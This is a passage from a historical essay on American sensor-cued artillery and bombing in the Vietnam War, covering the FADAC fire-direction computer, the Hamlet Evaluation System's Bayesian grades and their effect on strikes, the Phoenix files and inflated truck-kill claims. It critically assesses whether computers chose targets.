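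The army's first four sensors went to the 25th Infantry Division, which placed them near the Cambodian border. At 11 p.m. on 24 September 1968, the sensors detected movement at a trail junction. Heavy guns fired just north of the sensors, howitzers fired to the south to block the way out, and two mortars fired at the junction. In the morning, a patrol found seven bodies and about thirty trails of blood.

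The gunners could respond quickly because they had worked out their aim in advance. After planting a group of sensors, some units fired at the spot until the seismic sensors picked up the explosions, then kept the gun settings on file. Caine calls this "pre-aimed artillery" and considers it the key to the method. As of the end of 1969, gunners did not use the sensors to correct their fire during an attack or to judge its effect.

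The Air Force sent out a mobile version of the Nakhon Phanom centre, the Deployable Automatic Relay Terminal (DART), to read larger numbers of sensors. It consisted of several vans of equipment and an antenna on a 60-foot tower. The first began operating at Bien Hoa, near Saigon, on 1 March 1969. A relay station on Nui Ba Den mountain replaced the relay aircraft in May, but enemy raiders badly damaged it on 16 June, and the aircraft filled in for almost a month. A second DART opened at Pleiku, in the central highlands, in September.

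At Pleiku, an activation led to an attack in four steps:

1. The relay aircraft passed the sensor's signal to the DART.
2. The DART's crew read it and sent a report to an artillery base, less than a minute after the activation.
3. Army officers decided whether to fire and how many rounds to use.
4. The army obtained clearance to fire into that area.

Troops therefore did not automatically fire when a sensor was activated. Between March and June 1969, the 25th Infantry Division fired on about 68 per cent of the targets it received from the first DART, using about 13 rounds on each. The figure does not show why the division did not fire on the rest. Its officers may have doubted the signal, failed to get clearance or had no guns free.

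Seismic sensors detected only that the ground had shaken, so soldiers could wire a magnetic or infrared detector to them to learn more. A magnetic detector could help rule out animals such as buffalo, which carry no metal, but a farmer with a hoe could still set it off. Caine compared possible sensors along a truce line to a burglar alarm, because someone would still have to find out what had set them off.

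### The radar in the Delta

The 9th Infantry Division, in the flat, populous Mekong Delta south of Saigon, found many of its targets with a ground radar that troops called the "Big Eye", which could detect a walking person 12 kilometres away. Colonel Josiah Wallace, who had commanded the division's artillery, wrote in the U.S. Army Field Artillery School's *Instructional Aid Number 43* (1969) that the radar produced more artillery targets than any other source the division had.

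The radar showed movement but not uniforms or weapons. Officers judged whether a group was hostile by the time and place of the movement, the positions of friendly troops, and the distance to the nearest village. They then asked American and South Vietnamese commanders whether the people might be theirs, and cleared the attack with the district chief, the local South Vietnamese official. One battery fired three volleys at a group of ten or fewer, while every available battery fired at a group of thirty or more "until movement ceases".

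Wallace tested his crew by day, when an observer in a light aircraft could see what the radar had picked up. The crew counted people with more than 95 per cent accuracy, but it could count a party of farmers correctly without knowing they were farmers. One night, when others doubted the radar, an officer had the guns fire flares over a group of 10 to 15 and flew underneath in a helicopter. He saw a squad of armed men running for cover. This was a good way to check a sighting, but Wallace describes it as an answer to the doubters, not as a routine step before firing.

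The officers sometimes held their fire. On 9 May 1968, after a day of fighting, the radar tracked about 130 people as they crossed a stream and disappeared into a village. The gunners did not attack, because the area was populated.

Over five nights that April, the artillery fired 5,422 rounds at radar sightings in one district. Agents reported 180 enemy dead from the first night alone, but American troops could confirm no more than six bodies. Wallace's explanation is that the troops reached only a few of the target areas soon enough. That may account for the difference, but it also means that no American saw who had been in most of those areas. There was less doubt about the targets when the radar guided infantry, as it often did, because the soldiers could see whom they were fighting.

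### Asking permission

The district chief's approval was part of a wider clearance system. *Fire Support Coordination in the Republic of Vietnam*, a handbook from MACV, the American command, explains that a gunner might need permission to fire from as many as five military and political headquarters. American, South Vietnamese and other allied forces each had their own headquarters, and friendly troops, enemy troops and civilians were often mixed together.

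Artillerymen wanted shells to land within two minutes of a request. They seldom managed this near populated areas, because clearance took about seven minutes on average and sometimes never came. The handbook calls this "a source of constant concern and frustration". In some provinces the allies put their representatives in one room, which shortened the wait considerably.

A sensor report could reach the guns in under a minute, while permission to fire took seven minutes. For the gunners this was a bottleneck, but the officials they were waiting for might know that a wedding party or a militia patrol was out that night, which sensors could not show. Speeding up the whole attack would have required shortening or removing the permission step, since the others were already fast.

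### The gunners' computer

Computers helped most with the calculation. FADAC, the Field Artillery Digital Automatic Computer, worked out how to aim a gun to hit given coordinates. By 1969 it was the main way artillery units in Southeast Asia did this. The 1st Battalion, 83rd Artillery, received its machines in September 1967, after two officers and five enlisted men had taken a five-day course.

An operator entered data into FADAC on the position and height of the gun and the target, the type of shell and fuze, the weather, the temperature of the propellant, and the speed at which that gun's shells left the barrel. FADAC then simulated the shell's flight and gave the direction and elevation of the barrel and, for a shell meant to burst in the air, the fuze setting.

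Without a computer, soldiers calculated how to aim the guns using charts and printed tables. The tables gave separate corrections for wind, air density and other influences, even though these interact. For example, air temperature and wind both affect the drag on the shell. The soldiers also had to use a single average for the changing winds along the shell's path, whereas the FADAC computer could use the measurements for each layer of air.

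Without weather or gun data, FADAC and manual calculation agreed to within about 2 mils (a mil is 1/6,400 of a circle). At a range of 10 kilometres, a 2-mil error in direction moves the shell about 20 metres to one side. With good data, FADAC was more accurate than manual calculation, and it was not affected by fatigue.

FADAC calculated the shot, and people did everything else. An observer, or an officer with a sensor report, supplied the target. The officer in charge of the fire direction centre decided whether to shoot, with which guns and how many rounds. The crews set the fuzes, then loaded, aimed and fired the guns. The U.S. Army Field Artillery School told units to keep checking the machine, and thought the best check was to call up the numbers the operator had entered and make sure they were right. If someone had typed the wrong coordinates, FADAC would still calculate accurately,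 but the shot could be aimed at the wrong village.

One feature of FADAC dealt with where firing was allowed. An operator could store up to 21 circular no-fire areas, and the next version of the program was to hold 39. This safeguard depended on someone knowing which places to protect and entering them.

During the war, the army was developing a more ambitious system, the Tactical Fire Direction System (TACFIRE), but did not put it into service until the late 1970s. FADAC performed calculations that a person had requested, while TACFIRE was also meant to help with the related decisions. Observers would send their requests as digital messages. Computers at several headquarters would keep track of targets, guns and ammunition, and recommend which batteries should fire and what ammunition they should use. An officer could change or reject the recommendation.

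Dastrup (1994), in *Modernizing the King of Battle*, reports that many artillerymen of the early 1970s thought the guns under corps command and those under the divisions had often fought separate battles in Vietnam. TACFIRE would have helped with this by sharing information, but it would not have identified the people at the target. An officer using it would still have needed an observer or some other source for that.

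### The people sniffer

Some American helicopters carried a device that soldiers called the "people sniffer". It measured airborne ammonia, which people give off in sweat and urine. A crew flew low over the forest and watched for a rise in the reading, which might mean a group was hiding under the trees.

Animals give off ammonia too, and the device could not distinguish them from people. Citizendium's *Vietnam War ground technology* reports that many water buffalo became targets as a result. Even a reading from people did not show which side they were on. Farmers kept buffalo, and a herd was often a sign of a family nearby, so mistaking animals for people and mistaking civilians for the enemy could easily happen together.

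Citizendium nevertheless reports that the 9th Infantry Division considered the sniffer its best sensor, because soldiers in helicopters learned of a possible target at once and could act while it was still there. If they landed and searched, they had a chance to discover that the reading came from a buffalo, but nobody had that chance if a crew or an artillery battery simply fired at the reading. The sniffer's danger to farmers therefore depended mostly on what the Americans did after a reading.

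### Harassment and interdiction fire

American gunners often fired without any sensor reading. In harassment and interdiction fire, they shelled places the enemy might use, such as trail junctions and stream beds, at random times and usually at night. The shelling was meant to wear down the enemy's morale and make it harder for him to move, and the gunners did not expect to kill many people.

*The Limits of Fire Support* (Hawkins, 2013), a dissertation based on artillery records, found that this accounted for nearly 40 per cent of the US Army's artillery ammunition before 1968. In 1966 the army fired about 85 per cent of its shells without anyone observing where they landed.

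Major General Arthur Collins learned of the practice in October 1966, soon after he took command of the 4th Infantry Division. He was resting when the guns in his camp began firing. He ran out of his tent with a pistol, asking where the enemy was, and his men told him there was no attack. They fired nearly 700 rounds that night, which they said was routine. The next morning Collins told them it was wasteful and would do more harm than good. Shells fired at unconfirmed targets were unlikely to hit the enemy but quite likely to damage property and turn villagers against the Americans, and soldiers were risking their lives to haul the ammunition through ambushes.

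The army eventually cut back, mainly because of budget pressure, which Hawkins shows preceded each reduction. The share fell to just over 29 per cent in July 1968 and to nearly 10 per cent by January 1969, and the practice almost ended in 1970. The American command presented the change as a way to reduce South Vietnamese resentment only after the army had nearly stopped. The Marine Corps and the Australians kept firing this way at high rates until late 1970.

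Harassment fire skipped the first two of the six steps of an attack, detecting and identifying a target. An officer picked a point on a map based on what he thought people did there. Sensors had faults, but they gave him some evidence that someone or something was present. Replacing harassment fire with sensor-cued fire could therefore have made the shelling less indiscriminate, even though it added machinery to the process.

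### Free-fire zones

Charlie Company's *Free-Fire Zone*, a page on a veterans' website, defines a free-fire zone as an area cleared of civilians, in which soldiers assumed that anyone left was hostile. Soldiers could fire there without the clearance from South Vietnamese officials that they needed elsewhere for all but clearly defensive fire. By the time MACV issued its handbook, it no longer officially recognised the term and used "specified strike zone" for roughly the same thing.

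Officials approved a boundary on a map, and the people inside were supposed to leave. After that, a person's presence inside the boundary counted as evidence that he was an enemy. If a sensor went off at night two kilometres inside it, the artillery officer no longer had to call the district chief or ask whether the movement came from a soldier or a farmer. The procedure could be carried out with just a map and a field telephone. The presumption worked the same way whether officials drew the boundary or, as critics later claimed, computers did.

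The presumption that everyone who remained in a free-fire zone was an enemy was often unreliable. Some people never heard the warning, some were too old or ill to leave, and some came back to tend crops or graves. Crimes of War's *Free Fire Zones* argues that the zones therefore broke the laws of war. Civilians who stay after an army tells them to leave keep their protection, so the army may not treat everyone who remains as a target.

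According to the veterans' page, a zone did not release a commander from the laws of war or the rules of engagement. Formally, he still had to avoid attacking civilians. But the clearance call had been his best chance of learning that civilians were there, and the zone allowed him to skip it. A pilot or a patrol that could see the people might still hold fire, but a gunner ten kilometres away had only a set of coordinates, which gave him no reason to hesitate.

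### Mines from the air

Mines did the most to remove people from the moment of killing. The 1966 barrier plan called for aircraft to scatter about 20 million Gravel mines a month over the foot trails. A Gravel mine was a small cloth packet of explosive that could maim a foot. It was harmless while soaked in liquid refrigerant in the aircraft's dispenser and became live as the liquid evaporated on the ground. Dragontooth was a small plastic mine with a wing that made it spin like a sycamore seed as it fell.

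A mine went off when someone stepped on it, whether that person was a soldier, a conscripted porter or a child. No officer read a signal first, no one called a district chief, and no crew could refuse to fire. People had made all the decisions when they chose the trail and sent the aircraft, perhaps weeks earlier, and they could not reverse them.

Aircraft also dropped "button bomblets", about the size of an aspirin, to give the barrier's microphones more to pick up. They were supposed to make a noise underfoot without injuring anyone in shoes. The sensors would also help staff judge when a minefield had thinned out and needed more mines.

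By July 1968, Caine writes, the munitions had proved "relatively ineffective", and the Air Force was coming to use the sensors mainly for reconnaissance. The mines' design made poor results likely, because each mine worked only once and some types were meant to go dead after a time. Aircraft therefore had to keep dropping more on the same trails. The Air Force had little chance to do that after it shifted its targets from people on foot to trucks, and a mine made to injure a foot could do little more to a truck than damage a tyre.

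## Did computers choose which villages and people to attack?

Gunners and aircrews in South Vietnam often attacked places that somebody else had chosen. In his 1976 book *Computer Power and Human Reason*, Joseph Weizenbaum claimed that officers who did not understand their computers had let them choose which hamlets to bomb and which zones to declare open to fire. He used the example to support his wider argument that people should not give computers certain tasks, "independent of whether computers can be made to do them", in the words of a preface that the magazine Computers and People (1976) reprinted.

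Weizenbaum (1972), in *On the Impact of the Computer on Society*, had already made a vaguer version of the claim. He mentioned "target selection systems used in Vietnam" as examples of huge programs that teams had patched together over many years and no one fully understood any longer. He named no particular system and described no attack that a computer had chosen.

The Hamlet Evaluation System fits his later claim best because it used a computer to grade nearly every hamlet in South Vietnam. It did not cover Laos, so it had no part when officers there used sensor records to choose B-52 targets.

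### Who graded the hamlets

In October 1966 McNamara asked the CIA for a computer system that would measure progress in the countryside, where there was no front line. Belcher's *Sensing, Territory, Population* explains that McNamara admired a paper-based system the Marines had devised in 1965 and wanted something similar for every hamlet. A hamlet was a cluster of houses, and a village was the larger territory around it. Contractors working for the CIA and the Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency built the system and had it fully working by spring 1967. It produced monthly statistics and computer-drawn maps showing which side controlled each of more than 11,000 hamlets.

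The information came from American district advisers, army officers ranked major or above who lived in the districts they reported on. South Vietnam had 261 districts, and the typical one had 36 hamlets. *Aerial Bombing and Counterinsurgency in the Vietnam War* (Kocher, Pepinsky and Kalyvas, 2011) compares the adviser to the sheriff of a small American county trying to identify its dangerous neighbourhoods.

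Belcher calls the advisers "embodied sensors". Unlike a seismic sensor, an adviser had some chance of telling a farmer from a guerrilla. But advisers typically spoke little Vietnamese, so they depended on interpreters and local officials, who might have wanted their districts to look safe.

At first the adviser also chose the grade, from A for the most secure hamlets to E for the least. The computer only stored the grades, counted them and put them on maps. If a planner in 1968 used one of these grades to pick a target, he was relying on another officer's opinion.

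### From 169 answers to one letter

Two studies in 1968 found that the advisers' grades did not always match conditions in the hamlets, so the Americans hired a defence consulting firm to design a more objective measure. From July 1969 the advisers and their staffs answered 169 questions, some monthly and some quarterly, and the computer calculated the grade (Dell and Querubin 2018, *Nation Building Through Foreign Intervention*). They reported, for example, whether the village had a guerrilla squad, whether the Viet Cong collected taxes there, whether children could attend primary school and how many households owned a motor vehicle. The new method was being tested during 1969, and planners did not receive its grades until 1970.

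The designers sorted most of the questions into 19 groups. For each group, the computer started with equal probabilities that the hamlet was an A, B, C, D or E. It then revised these probabilities after each answer using Bayes's rule, a formula for updating probabilities with new evidence. An answer that was common in secure hamlets and rare in insecure ones made the higher grades more likely.

Suppose the question is whether armed guerrillas entered the hamlet last month, and the adviser answers no. The chances in the third column are invented:

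| Class | Points | Chance of a "no" in a hamlet of this class | Probability before the answer | Probability after it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 90% | 20% | 39.1% |
| B | 4 | 70% | 20% | 30.4% |
| C | 3 | 40% | 20% | 17.4% |
| D | 2 | 20% | 20% | 8.7% |
| E | 1 | 10% | 20% | 4.3% |

The score is the average number of points, weighted by the new probabilities:

(5 × 0.391) + (4 × 0.304) + (3 × 0.174) + (2 × 0.087) + (1 × 0.043) = 3.91

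The computer carried the new probabilities into the next question. After the last question in the group, it rounded the score to the nearest whole number, so 3.91 would become a 4, or B. It then combined the groups' rounded scores two or three at a time until a single grade remained. To combine two, it averaged them and rounded down. Between 1970 and 1971 the system's managers changed how it combined the groups so that economic questions counted for less.

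All this rounding could separate hamlets that were almost identical. Here are three invented hamlets, with only two groups of questions to keep the example short:

| Hamlet | Military score | Political score | After rounding | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 3.60 | 3.49 | 4 and 3 | 3 (C) |
| Q | 3.60 | 3.51 | 4 and 4 | 4 (B) |
| R | 4.40 | 3.49 | 4 and 3 | 3 (C) |

P and Q get different grades even though they differ by only two hundredths of a point on one score, which might come down to how an adviser answered one minor question. Rounding also gives R a lower grade than Q, even though R's average before rounding is higher, at about 3.9 against 3.6.

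A planner could not have noticed this, because the computer never printed or saved the unrounded scores and the reports gave only each hamlet's final grade.

The probabilities in the calculation came from people too. For one group of questions, the designers sent military field officers a survey inviting them to help design "a Bayesian processor". The officers' estimates varied widely, so the designers threw out the most extreme ones and averaged the rest.

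Weizenbaum's complaint that officers did not understand their computers therefore partly applies here. The probabilities were secret, so an adviser could not know how an answer would change the grade, and a planner could not tell a strong B from a weak one. But his 1972 remark that such systems ran on "rules and criteria no one knows explicitly" does not fit this one, because the designers had written the rules down. Dell and Querubin found the probability tables among uncatalogued papers at Fort McNair and, with the advisers' answers, could reproduce all the rounded scores on the surviving tapes.

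### Did a lower grade bring more bombs?

Because the rounding was arbitrary, Dell and Querubin could measure the effect of a grade. Hamlets that scored just above and just below the line between two grades were much alike, so if the lower-graded ones later came under more fire, the grade was probably the reason. The main comparison covers about 12,000 hamlets between 1970 and 1972 and includes each one once, when its score first came close to a line.

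In the quarter after grading, the share of months with air or artillery strikes near inhabited areas was 5.4 percentage points higher for hamlets just below a line than for those just above it. The average share was 28 per cent. The difference amounts to about one extra month with a strike nearby during the quarter for every six hamlets just below the line.

Two checks make it hard to explain this as chance. Hamlets on either side of the line had come under similar amounts of fire before the grading. The grades from the 1969 trial, which the computer calculated but nobody sent out, had no effect on later strikes. So somebody seems to have read the grades that were sent out and acted on them.

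It is less certain who used the grades to choose targets. The figures on strikes come from the advisers' forms, which did not separate bombs from shells. Dell and Querubin attribute the extra strikes on lower-graded hamlets mainly to aircraft because the grade had no immediate effect on where ground troops operated. That is weak support, since an artillery battery can fire at a new place without moving. Air Force records also suggest that more bombs fell near these hamlets, but the records are incomplete and the estimate is imprecise. Kocher and colleagues, using a different measure, found almost no bombing close to hamlets in their data for the second half of 1971. Some of the extra fire was probably artillery, in which case army officers or district officials, as well as air planners, may have been using the grades.

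The Americans were concentrating their bombs on Viet Cong hamlets before the computed grades went out. According to figures from Kocher and colleagues, in September 1969 aircraft bombed within two kilometres of 289 of the 709 hamlets that had been under full Viet Cong control in July (41 per cent), but only 10 of the 1,103 under full government control. Planners could tell roughly where to bomb without the new calculation, perhaps from the advisers' own letters and from reports by troops and pilots.

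### How a grade could reach a target list

According to Dell and Querubin, the computer did not turn its grades into a list of targets. Corps commanders, the generals in charge of South Vietnam's military regions, planned most air attacks in advance and had a quota of flights to use. More than half of the attacks were not responses to immediate intelligence. Planners allocating the week's missions considered hamlet security along with the commander's goals for the region, the safety and location of friendly troops, and enemy movements.

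The documentary evidence for this is a 1969 Project CHECO report that Dell and Querubin cite. Planners did not receive the computed grades until 1970, so the report can only show that they considered hamlet security under the older system. The evidence that they used the computed grades is statistical.

Dell and Querubin sometimes describe the grades' role more strongly. Their abstract refers to "an algorithm used to target air strikes", and they wrote in an online summary that the Americans used the scores "to decide which ones to bomb". Their results fit the more modest description better. If the grade had determined the targets, strikes should have jumped by much more than 5.4 points at the line between grades, although that figure is an average over the four lines and there could have been a larger jump at one of them. The grades did have some effect, because otherwise there would have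 been no jump.

The grades probably mattered most when planners had the least other information. A commander who had good intelligence about a headquarters in a particular village would have bombed it whatever its grade. Before 1968, planners had to answer a detailed set of questions before assigning a flight, but the military simplified this process as the air war grew. An officer with a quota of flights and little information about individual hamlets could easily have found a ready-made letter grade useful. He was still free to choose a different hamlet, though he might have had little reason to.

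Kocher and colleagues note that the rules also required a South Vietnamese province chief or someone higher to approve every American air strike, but that approval was easy to get. Dell and Querubin cite evidence that some officials approved strikes across their whole area in advance. Officials therefore kept the authority to refuse, although some hardly used it. A hamlet's grade could also have influenced approval, if officials approved strikes more readily near a C hamlet than near a B. The statistics cannot separate the grade's effect on the choice of targets from its effect on their approval.

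Belcher writes that analysis of the hamlet data shaped both military operations and development aid. But Dell and Querubin found that the computed grades had no immediate effect on American or South Vietnamese ground operations or on the presence of development teams. The only other use of hamlet grades they could find was in the Accelerated Pacification Campaign, which began in 1968 and aimed to drive the Viet Cong out of D and E hamlets. Officials in that campaign openly chose hamlets by grade, but advisers, rather than a computer, had assigned the grades.

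Weizenbaum was therefore partly right about the hamlets. From 1970, a computer's grade influenced which ones came under fire, and the officers who used the grade could not see how the computer had produced it. But commanders and their staffs still chose the targets, and the grade was only one of the things they considered. His claim has much less support for the years before 1970, when advisers gave the grades.

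### What the bombing did

A grade's small initial effect could grow over time, depending on how bombing affected the hamlet's security.

Kocher and colleagues studied 10,075 hamlets in the second half of 1969. They took the location of each air attack from pilots' post-flight reports and counted a hamlet as bombed if an attack fell within two kilometres of its centre. Among hamlets under full Viet Cong control in July, 74 per cent of those bombed in September were still under full control in December, compared with 51 per cent of those not bombed. Among hamlets under moderate Viet Cong control, 39 per cent of those bombed had become contested or come under government control, compared with nearly 50 per cent of those not bombed.

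Commanders may have bombed the places where they were already losing, so these figures alone do not show that bombing helped the Viet Cong. Kocher and colleagues therefore matched bombed hamlets with unbombed ones that had similar populations, wealth, terrain, distance from the border and earlier levels of control. Bombing still seemed to help the Viet Cong. A contested hamlet was about 8 percentage points more likely to come under moderate Viet Cong control if it had been bombed, and one the Viet Cong fully controlled was about 13 points more likely to stay that way.

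Matching can account only for recorded differences. Kocher and colleagues therefore also used each hamlet's level of control in July and August to predict its bombing in September, then used that prediction to estimate the bombing's effect. This works only if, after allowing for control in September, control in July and August was related to control in December only through the bombing. Dell and Querubin think that unlikely, and I expect most readers to agree, since a well-organised guerrilla group can affect a hamlet in both summer and winter.

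Dell and Querubin's comparison avoids this problem, because the hamlets on either side of a line had similar levels of guerrilla activity beforehand. They estimated what happened when a hamlet went from no strikes to the average level:

| Outcome | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Viet Cong guerrilla squad in the village | up 27 |
| Viet Cong political organisation active | up 25 |
| Viet Cong attack on local forces, officials or civilians | up 9 |
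| Local government collects taxes | down 25 |
| Access to primary school | down 16 |
| Participation in non-communist civic groups | down 13 |

The direction of these results is more certain than their size. For the guerrilla squads, the margin of error ranges from about 5 to 49 points. The estimates also apply only to hamlets that came under fire because of their grade, not to places where planners had better information.

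Both studies rely on the advisers' reports, which critics have long said made the war look better than it was. David Donovan, who saw advisers collect the data, wrote in a memoir that they were overworked, rushed the forms or left them to subordinates, and raised the ratings to show progress. Kocher and colleagues reply that inflating the ratings everywhere would not affect a comparison between hamlets, and that nobody would have faked data to show that American bombing was failing. Dell and Querubin found similar patterns in separate military records and opinion surveys.

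When bombing made a hamlet less secure, the advisers' next answers reflected this, the computer lowered the hamlet's score, and more strikes became likely. For hamlets that had once fallen just below a rounding threshold, the share of months under fire was on average 4.4 percentage points higher from then until the American withdrawal. An officer might have thought he was responding to a village that had turned hostile, without knowing that a rounding error had helped make it so.

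### Did computers draw the free-fire zones?

The other half of Weizenbaum's claim has much less evidence behind it. Officials and commanders were drawing free-fire zones before the Hamlet Evaluation System existed. *A My Lai a Month*, an investigation of civilian killings in the Mekong Delta, blames the zones there on commanders who wanted a high body count. Dell and Querubin looked for other uses of the hamlet grades and did not find that they were used to draw free-fire zones.

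An officer could still have looked at a computer-drawn map, seen a cluster of badly graded hamlets and put a boundary around them. That would have given the computer some influence, much as the grades influenced bombing, but nothing in these studies shows that it happened. The same files could also have discouraged him by showing that an area he wanted to treat as empty was full of people. According to Belcher, they were the only comprehensive record of where hamlets were and how many people lived in them.

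### The Phoenix files

The Phoenix programme targeted individual members of the Viet Cong's civilian organisation, who collected taxes, found recruits and ran villages. The CIA and the American command set it up with the South Vietnamese government in 1967 and 1968 to break up that organisation. Officials wanted to capture these people, kill them or persuade them to defect, and used the word "neutralise" for all three. The Phoenix files listed suspected members, while the hamlet forms recorded whether the organisation was active in a place.

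The suspects' names came from informers, prisoners, defectors and captured papers. South Vietnamese police and intelligence officers, with American advisers, collected the names at district centres and kept files on the suspects. From 1969, staff also used a computer to record suspects' names, the positions they were thought to hold and what had happened to them, so that officials could sort the records and count results.

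Belcher includes Phoenix among the operations for which computers were "integral". That is plausible for its record-keeping, but sorting names is different from choosing which people to list. Police, militia and special units went after the suspects, and provincial committees decided whether to detain prisoners without trial. Many of the dead were killed in ordinary military operations, and officials identified them as members of the organisation only afterwards.

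The computer could still have made a false accusation more dangerous. If an informer named a neighbour because of a quarrel over land, the entry would look just like an accurate one, and a printed list might seem more reliable than the informer. The computer could not check the accusation. Someone had to go back to the informer or find another person who knew the suspect, and officials had quotas to meet, which gave them a reason not to look too closely.

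## How well did the system work, and how was that measured?

The Seventh Air Force reported more wrecked trucks in southern Laos each dry season until 1971. The figures come from Commando Hunt, a series of seven bombing campaigns against the Ho Chi Minh Trail from autumn 1968 until North Vietnam invaded the South in spring 1972. The totals include trucks that aircrews found by eye or with their own equipment, as well as those the ground sensors detected.

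| Dry season | Destroyed | Damaged | Total claimed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1968–69 | 4,356 | 1,653 | 6,009 |
| 1969–70 | 6,428 | 3,604 | 10,032 |
| 1970–71 | about half | about half | 20,926 |

Nalty writes that new criteria later cut the last total by about 1,500 trucks, but the claims for all four dry seasons up to 1972 still came to about 46,000. In 1971, analysts at Nakhon Phanom estimated that only about 3,375 trucks were working in southern Laos at any one time. If the estimate and the claims were both right, aircraft hit the equivalent of the whole fleet about six times in one season.

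### From a fire to a tonnage

The Seventh Air Force counted a truck as destroyed if an observer reported it destroyed or an aerial photograph showed that it was. Colonel William Fairbrother, who commanded a special operations wing, said his crews claimed a kill only if the truck blew up or burned. But most attacks took place at night, and crews in fast aircraft struggled to judge the size or order of explosions.

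The headquarters then estimated the supplies lost from the number of trucks hit. In 1968–69 it counted 2.09 tons for each destroyed truck and 0.52 tons for each damaged one. A year later the analysts counted one ton per truck, and only for trucks heading south, because they assumed the others were empty.

The analysts also counted each fire or secondary explosion, meaning one that a bomb set off in stored fuel or ammunition, as 750 pounds of supplies destroyed. On 24 March 1970 the figure rose to 1,000 pounds, because intelligence suggested that the dumps held more than previously thought. The same number of explosions therefore produced an estimate of destroyed supplies that was a third higher than before.

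Finally, the analysts subtracted the losses from the amount they believed had entered Laos. For 1969–70 the sum was:

66,196 tons entered − 31,954 tons destroyed − 15,266 tons used on the way = 18,976 tons delivered

The analysts calculated the 18,976 tons by subtraction rather than measuring it, so any error in the other numbers affected it. If the aircraft had destroyed only half as much as claimed, 34,953 tons would have got through, or 84 per cent more. The analysts also first set the starting figure far too low, partly because important sensors near the Mu Gia Pass had failed early and partly because they did not know about a new fuel pipeline. They corrected this in their final report, but a group of officials from several agencies in Washington thought an adjustment of that size cast doubt on the whole method.

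Even uncorrected, the figure of 18,976 tons was less encouraging than it looked. It comes to about 105 tons a day over the 181-day campaign, and in early 1969 the same headquarters had estimated that enemy forces in the South needed 43 tons a day for normal activity. The analysts must have thought the need had grown, since they also concluded that the enemy drew another 11,919 tons from stockpiles in Laos.

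Later estimates of how much got through differed widely:

| Who made the estimate | Period | Share of cargo that reached South Vietnam |
|---|---|---|
| Seventh Air Force | 1968–69 | 18% |
| Seventh Air Force | 1969–70 | 29% |
| Seventh Air Force | 1970–71 | 12% |
| General Momyer, looking back | 1970–71 | about 25% |
| Thomas Thayer, a Pentagon analyst, looking back | The campaign as a whole | more than two-thirds |

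Major General George Keegan, the Seventh Air Force's intelligence chief in 1968–69, described with some pride in 1974 how his staff had tried to measure "every pound of supplies" that entered the trail. But he also said, looking back, that air power could impede no more than 10 to 15 per cent of the enemy's supply effort, whereas his headquarters had reported at the time that 82 per cent of the cargo failed to arrive.

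### Checking the claims

In 1970–71 the Air Force tried to check its figures with videotape. AC-130 crews claimed 12,741 trucks that season, and they recorded the pictures from their gunships' television cameras and heat sensors. Interpreters who watched the tapes could confirm no more than half of the reported hits, and a hit did not always destroy the truck. The unconfirmed hits may still have been real, because fires and exploding shells blinded both kinds of sensor.

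Aerial photographs had similar problems. Haze, cloud and trees hid the roads, and an aircraft usually could not photograph a truck hit at night until morning. By then a road crew might have dragged the wreck into the forest. A missing wreck was therefore poor evidence that the truck had survived, and it did not show that a truck had been there at all.

Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that the CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency devised a formula that discounted 75 per cent of what pilots claimed. This would reduce the 1970–71 total to about 5,200. The magazine calls the discount arbitrary, and it seems to have been based on a judgement about how much pilots exaggerated rather than a count of wrecks. The Defense Intelligence Agency had earlier encouraged the Air Force's method of counting.

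In April 1971 the staff of a Senate subcommittee wrote that most American officials did not take the Air Force's figures for truck kills seriously. They said that the previous year's total greatly exceeded the number of trucks the embassy believed to be "in all of North Vietnam", and that officials usually cut the figures by about 30 per cent. That would still leave more than 14,000 trucks for 1970–71, while the CIA put the whole North Vietnamese fleet at about 6,000. A Defense Intelligence Agency model of the fleet ran out of trucks 14 times in 1969, even though the agency used fewer kills than the Air Force claimed.

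Claims could exceed the size of the fleet without anyone lying, because mechanics could repair a damaged truck that another pilot hit a month later, and North Vietnam's allies kept sending new ones. Eduard Mark, an Air Force historian quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine, found "a rough correspondence" between the trucks North Vietnam imported and those the Air Force claimed to have destroyed in Laos. He thought the claims were a reasonable place to start, but did not think this correspondence proved them.

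Mark's comparison holds up fairly well over several years. North Vietnam imported fewer than 6,000 trucks a year from 1968 to 1970, or fewer than 18,000 in all, and the Air Force claimed to have destroyed about 10,800 in the first two dry seasons. The comparison works less well for 1970–71, when the Air Force claimed nearly 10,000 trucks destroyed in one season. Imports did rise in 1971, but Nalty points out that most of the Soviet trucks arrived at least six weeks before the invasion of March 1972, so North Vietnam may have wanted them to cover the losses it expected in the invasion. Trucks also wear out quickly on mountain tracks, and some never went near Laos.

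The Air Force probably destroyed several thousand trucks, but its totals were probably much too high. The surviving checks are too weak to show by how much. General Momyer, a supporter of bombing, later said the damage was very difficult to assess when claims sometimes came to twice the enemy's total inventory.

### How much did the sensors contribute?

The published totals do not show how many of these trucks the ground sensors found. In 1970–71 the gunships accounted for about 61 per cent of the claims. Their crews received reports from Nakhon Phanom but mostly found their own targets.

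The timed strikes of Commando Bolt depended on the sensors more than any other attacks did. In 1969–70 the jets that flew them received credit for 888 trucks in 1,848 attacks, and the slower teams with an observer for 164 trucks in 378 flights. Together they made about a tenth of the season's claims and averaged roughly one truck for every two attacks. AC-130s claimed between five and six trucks a flight in the same season. Even the low figure for the timed strikes is doubtful, because haze and cloud could hide fires and explosions or distort their size. Major General Alton Slay, who ran the Seventh Air Force's operations in 1972, did not think anyone could prove "that we killed a single truck with the Commando Bolt operation".

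After the first campaign, the Seventh Air Force sent a questionnaire to gunship crews, forward air controllers and staff officers, and 159 replied. When asked what had most influenced their planning, 27 per cent named the sensor network and 56 per cent named sightings from the air. Seventy-three per cent called the centre's contribution valuable or highly valuable, and only 4 per cent said its analysts had been wrong as much as half the time. However, some respondents worked at the centre, and pilots could judge a report only when they had found either the trucks or an empty road.

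Brigadier General Chester Butcher, who commanded the centre in 1969–70, was more sceptical than the people who used its reports. He argued that forward air controllers already found more trucks in the dry season than the available aircraft could attack, and that the sensors merely confirmed "what we already know". General John Ryan, the Air Force chief of staff, agreed that there were more targets than aircraft. He still thought the sensors useful for showing gunship crews where to look, but considered it debatable whether they had been worth the money.

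Some reports also arrived too late. In a 15-day test in May 1970, the airborne command post received reports from Nakhon Phanom an average of 13 minutes after the last truck of a convoy had left a string of sensors in the far south of Laos. At 15 kilometres an hour, the truck would have gone more than three kilometres by then. When the crew of a relay aircraft read the same kind of signals on board, they could alert a gunship before a five-truck convoy had finished passing the sensors. The delay came from sending the data to a distant centre and processing it there.

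### Hiding from the sensors

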